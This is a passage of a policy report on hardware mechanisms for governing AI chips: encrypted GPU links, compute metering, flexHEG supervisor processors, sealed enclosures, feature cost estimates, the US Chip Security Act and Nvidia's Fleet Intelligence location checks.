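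If a model has 100 billion parameters and the GPUs exchange a two-byte correction for each one after every training step, each exchange totals 200 GB. That takes 0.2 seconds at 1,000 GB per second and more than three minutes at 1 GB per second. A developer can combine corrections and exchange them only once every hundred steps, which brings the average at the slower speed down to two seconds per step. A regulator would therefore have to account for such methods when setting the slow speed, and revise it as they improve.

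Checking GPUs' identities when the machine starts is not enough, because an owner could wire in unapproved GPUs afterward. Encrypting the links prevents this, since only the approved GPUs have the keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes encrypted cluster formation among its design options. The B200 can already encrypt its links, but this slows training, as Asad and Grunseid measured.

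Data centers also replace GPUs often. A replacement is not in the original set, so someone has to sign a new list before it can join. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for mechanisms that adapt to different chips and network layouts, and lists cost, effect on operations and lead time among the open research questions.

### Metering and attestation of workloads

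A meter counts the calculations a GPU performs and signs the total. The count matters because some laws on frontier AI use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a very large training run. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, while 10,000 such GPUs would need 116 days. One GPU's total therefore shows very little about the size of a training run, so the verifier must know which GPUs took part and add up their totals.

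A count also can't show whether a chip is training a model or using it to answer customers' questions. For that, the verifier needs evidence about the job itself. Current attestation doesn't provide it, since the H100's signed report covers the GPU's identity, firmware and settings. Confidential computing further limits the evidence because it is designed to hide precise timings, so a governance meter would have to report something coarser, such as one total per day.

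The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a three-part study for ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Toward a Global Regime* describes a small supervisor processor next to each accelerator that observes its instructions and data transfers. The processor proves that the accelerator has stayed within agreed limits without revealing the owner's data. The limits could cover the number of operations, the size of the training data or the model's architecture.

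Petrie and Aarne consider building the supervisor, which they call a guarantee processor, into new accelerators or adding it to existing ones. They also consider changing only firmware and software. One of their designs is an interlock, which guards the path that data has to take out of the accelerator and so must keep up with the traffic. A typical fast network connection carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, far more than the AES circuit in a root of trust like OpenTitan can encrypt. Network cards already contain much faster encryption circuits, which may be why Petrie and Aarne look at repurposing the card as the guard.

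According to *Toward a Global Regime*, flexHEGs are unavailable, their timetable is uncertain, and they will probably need significant research before anyone can use them at scale.

### Sealed enclosures

All of these features fail if the owner can reach the circuits, so Petrie and Aarne pair the guarantee processor with a secure enclosure around the accelerator. A tamper-responding enclosure detects an intrusion and erases the keys, which requires sensors and a power source that works when the machine is unplugged. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows that somebody has opened it. Either kind has to let in electricity and data and let out the heat of a chip that may draw a kilowatt, and an attacker could try to get in through any of these openings.

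Tamper evidence is useless unless somebody looks. If an owner has altered a fraction f of the GPUs and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the boxes have been altered, 300 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the owner has 50,000 GPUs or five million. If 0.1% have been altered, the same chance takes about 3,000 inspections. These figures assume that inspectors recognize every altered box, that the owner can't predict which ones they will open, and that inspectors know how many GPUs there should be, since a smuggled GPU won't be there to inspect.

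### A rough price for each feature

The table applies the cost formula from the preceding section to a run the size of Nvidia's Blackwell and to a small company's run, assuming a GPU price of $35,000 for both. Only the slowdown from encrypted links is a measured value. The other inputs are assumptions chosen to show which kind of cost dominates.

| Feature | Assumptions | Per GPU, 4.75 million made | Per GPU, 50,000 made |
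|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in firmware | 20 engineers for one year at $300,000 each | $1.30 | $120 |
| License in firmware | The same work, plus one idle day in a five-year life | $20 | $139 |
| License in thousands of blocks | $50 million design; 0.07–1.9% of the chip's transistors | $37–$660 | $1,030–$1,650 |
| Encrypted links | 10–19% slower training for a customer who trains constantly | $3,500–$6,650 | $3,500–$6,650 |
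| Supervisor processor | $50 million design, 5 mm² of silicon, 1% slowdown | $367 | $1,356 |
| Inspection of sealed boxes, without the boxes | 300 inspections at $500 each | $0.03 | $3 |

The low end of the range for the license blocks is based on 1,000 blocks of 10,000 gates each, and the high end on 5,000 blocks of 50,000 gates each. Both are for a GPU with 54 billion transistors, the figure in Leef's slides, and are based on the assumption that the blocks take the place of computing circuits.

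A license in firmware costs little to write, but a failed renewal can be expensive. A $35,000 GPU with a five-year life loses about $19 in value each day it sits idle. If a fault in the licensing service stopped all 4.75 million GPUs for one day, the loss would be about $91 million, well above the assumed $50 million cost of designing a security block. Nobody would want all the licenses to expire at once, and an operator would want several weeks of licenses in reserve, though a longer reserve would also give a smuggler more time to use the chips.

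The most expensive feature in the table, the link limit, uses circuits that Nvidia already sells. A customer who mostly generates long answers would lose about 3%, or roughly $1,000, so the limit might cost an inference company a small fraction of what it costs a model developer. That fits its purpose of making large training runs harder, but customers in approved countries would also bear the cost unless the maker turned the feature off for them.

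The table excludes the cost of delay. At the $650 million per month estimated for Blackwell, one extra week would cost around $150 million, or $32 per GPU, which is more than either firmware feature costs. Firmware can largely avoid this risk because it can ship after the hardware, but license blocks and supervisor processors cannot.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have concentrated on location verification, the cheapest of these features. As introduced in May 2025, the House's *Chip Security Act* gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require it on advanced AI chips before export. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips, had told Reuters earlier that year that he also wanted to stop GPUs from booting without a proper license.

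The bill as introduced left stronger measures to a study. According to an unofficial copy at Congress.wiki, the Secretary would report within a year on further mechanisms, including the cost of tampering with them at scale. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* adds that the bill avoids kill switches, excludes consumer hardware and leaves throttling for the study.

Later drafts also relaxed the location requirement. Under an amendment that the House Rules Committee published, a "chip security mechanism" can be periodic on-site audits, certifications by a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, or ping-based location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the same choices in the version before Congress that November. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the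 chip's circuitry, depending on the rules the Commerce Department writes.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defense bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the chip bill in the final defense bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, published the next day. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

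The only official cost assessment is *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost the government. The office expects the Commerce Department to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million by 2031. It estimates that the cost to companies that need no export license but have to answer the department's questions would be below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant private mandate.

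Neither figure estimates the cost of a chip feature. CBO doesn't count new conditions for an export license as a mandate, because nobody has a right to a license. The cost of developing and running location checks falls under those conditions, so the estimate leaves it out. The $45 per GPU that comes from dividing $214 million by 4.75 million GPUs is therefore not meaningful. The Standard's news report *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says only that the measure could create compliance costs for Nvidia.

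### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia presented its own location service as optional monitoring software for data centers, and stressed that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use it to confirm the identity and location of their GPUs when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, audits them.

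The software consists of a small program on each server and a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program, whose code is public, reads temperature, power use, errors and similar data but can't change the server's settings. For the integrity check, which runs daily or on request, the program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs them with a certificate that leads back to Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's service compares the measurements with reference values from its own firmware builds and returns a pass or a fail.

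Nvidia's technical post explains this check in detail but doesn't explain how the service estimates location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server telemetry and communication delays, and Morales's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (2026) describes the location as approximate. If the service times only the server's reply, and not the GPU's own signature, an owner could leave the server in Singapore and fetch the signature from a GPU somewhere else.

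Fleet Intelligence also monitors only a little over 100,000 GPUs, including older models, which is equal to about 2% of the expected Blackwell production run. Attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, Fleet Intelligence offers monitoring without the signed check. An owner can also uninstall the software, so the useful signal is often that a GPU isn't reporting. That GPU may have been smuggled or may just be broken, and Nvidia still sends people to customers' sites to look.

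The service is free to Nvidia's customers, which doesn't show what it costs Nvidia. But the company evidently thought the service worth offering for fleet management a year before making it compulsory for anyone. Data center operators want to know about overheating GPUs, and a location report can be sent with the same data at almost no extra cost.

### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. Foster responded that Nvidia representatives had told him privately they could implement the requirements. Newsroom America took his account from MIT Technology Review. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is better evidence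 that it can implement them, at least for a check in software.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's earlier statement that software-based verification was "technically feasible to develop". It also accuses the trade associations of circular reasoning, because they want proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect, but companies have little reason to deploy it globally without the law.

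The industry has a point about scale. Suppose network faults cause a daily check to wrongly flag one GPU in a thousand. That would be harmless in a demonstration with ten GPUs, but 4.75 million GPUs would produce 4,750 false alarms a day, far more than ten new government employees could investigate. Repeating failed checks would remove most false alarms, but not those caused by lasting faults, such as a data center's traffic taking a long detour. Fleet Intelligence could now supply real error rates from 100,000 GPUs if Nvidia chose to publish them.

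Nvidia's insistence on having no kill switch points to a different problem. Anyone who steals the keys to a remote shutdown could disable a whole country's data centers, and foreign customers might fear that the US government would do so deliberately. This is a strong objection to expiring licenses but a very weak one to a check that only reads a GPU's location. Even then, trade secrets are a concern, because a record of when and how hard GPUs run reveals something about their owner's business.

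### How far AISS carries over

Much of what a governance feature needs was on the list of parts for AISS's security engines.

| Feature | In the planned AISS engines or their key service | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | PUF, keys, cryptographic unit, register of identities | Timing servers and a fast path for the reply |
| Expiring license | Timers, logic locking, upgradable policies | A check that repeats while the chip runs |
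| Link limit | Identities, firewall inside the chip | Control over links between chips |
| Metering | Monitor that checks the running chip | Trusted totals and a way to interpret them |
| Sealed enclosure | None | Seal, sensors and inspectors |

Logic locking is the feature most like a license, but a locked chip unlocks once, at startup, and then works until someone turns it off. Ye and Ikeda's lock is closer to what a license needs because it unlocks again at every switch into the operating system. It reduces system-call speed by almost a third, which is a reason to tie the check to a less frequent event.

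Nvidia wouldn't necessarily save much by using AISS's tools, even with a longer list of shared parts. The tools were meant for companies without Nvidia's security teams, and by the estimate in the preceding section, they would save Nvidia less than $4 per Blackwell GPU. Nvidia also wrote Fleet Intelligence without changing the silicon.

Nvidia has lacked a commercial reason to add such features. In a second report, published in December 2024, CNAS suggested creating one by exempting chips with approved features from new export restrictions. Epoch's figures imply a margin of about $28,600 on a Blackwell GPU, so a $50 million feature would pay for itself after about 1,750 additional sales. But the exemption would add no sales if Nvidia could sell every GPU it makes to other buyers, as it nearly can when memory and packaging are scarce.

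The threat model carries over less well than the parts. AISS generally counted the chip's legitimate user among the defenders, whereas the owner of a smuggled GPU is the attacker, and the program's four attack surfaces left out some of the physical methods open to him. Whether he bothers is partly a matter of arithmetic. An attack is profitable when

F/n + a < m

where F is the cost of developing it, n the number of GPUs, a the cost of applying it to each one, and m the extra price a freed GPU fetches. Suppose F is $5 million, a is $1,000 and m is $10,000. With 10,000 GPUs the attack costs $1,500 each and pays handsomely. With 100 it costs $51,000 each. The same protection could thus deter a small dealer and fail against an organized network, while a government that wants the GPUs for weapons research may not care about profit at all. The Chip Security Act's planned study of tampering costs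 would supply estimates of F and a, which protection designers rarely publish.

International agreements would require chips that rival countries can both trust, which AISS's tools didn't aim to provide. If the United States and China limited large training runs, each would want to verify the other's chips and would suspect them of containing a backdoor. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) therefore calls for mechanisms that are fully open source, auditable and able to withstand tampering by states. A foreign inspector would also have to confirm that the chip in the data center matches the open design. One way is to take chips at random, remove their layers and compare the circuits with the published layout.

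Several AISS protections would make it harder for an inspector from a rival state to verify a governance feature. Logic locking and obfuscation are meant to stop people from understanding a chip by examining it, which is what the inspector would need to do. Cron and Wang wanted the tools to hide how some protections work. A verifiable governance block would leave these protections out, or publish their keys, and rely on cryptography that stays secure when everybody knows the design. The rest of the accelerator's design could stay secret only if the inspector could be sure that nothing in it bypasses the block.

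Other parts of the program would help an inspector. Srivastava's planned tests address hardware Trojans, which a rival state would fear. Two governments could also share a register like the Asset Management Infrastructure's distributed ledger without either controlling it. *Embedded Off-Switches* mentions designs that require several parties to approve a chip's use. If approval from any two of three parties were enough, no single government could shut down the others' GPUs.

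AISS's approach would plausibly also shorten the work for expert teams. Every exporter has to follow the same governance rules, so companies have less reason to compete over these features than over speed. CNAS notes that similar mechanisms already protect commercial products, including Apple's Secure Enclave and Google's systems for verifying its chips. If five accelerator companies each spent $50 million on their own block, the total would be $250 million. If they instead shared one $50 million block and each spent $10 million to integrate it, the total would be $100 million. A company making 50,000 chips would see its design cost fall from $1,000 to $400 per chip. Foreign inspectors would also have one design to study instead of five.

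Competitors already share one block of this kind, Caliptra, and CITADEL's wrappers suggest how software could connect such a block to many different circuits. The $10 million figure is doubtful because CITADEL's generator handles chips with a single clock and a conventional bus, while an accelerator has many clocks and its own high-speed network between blocks. A license or metering block would have to connect to those clocks and that network, where a mistake slows the whole chip or delays its release.
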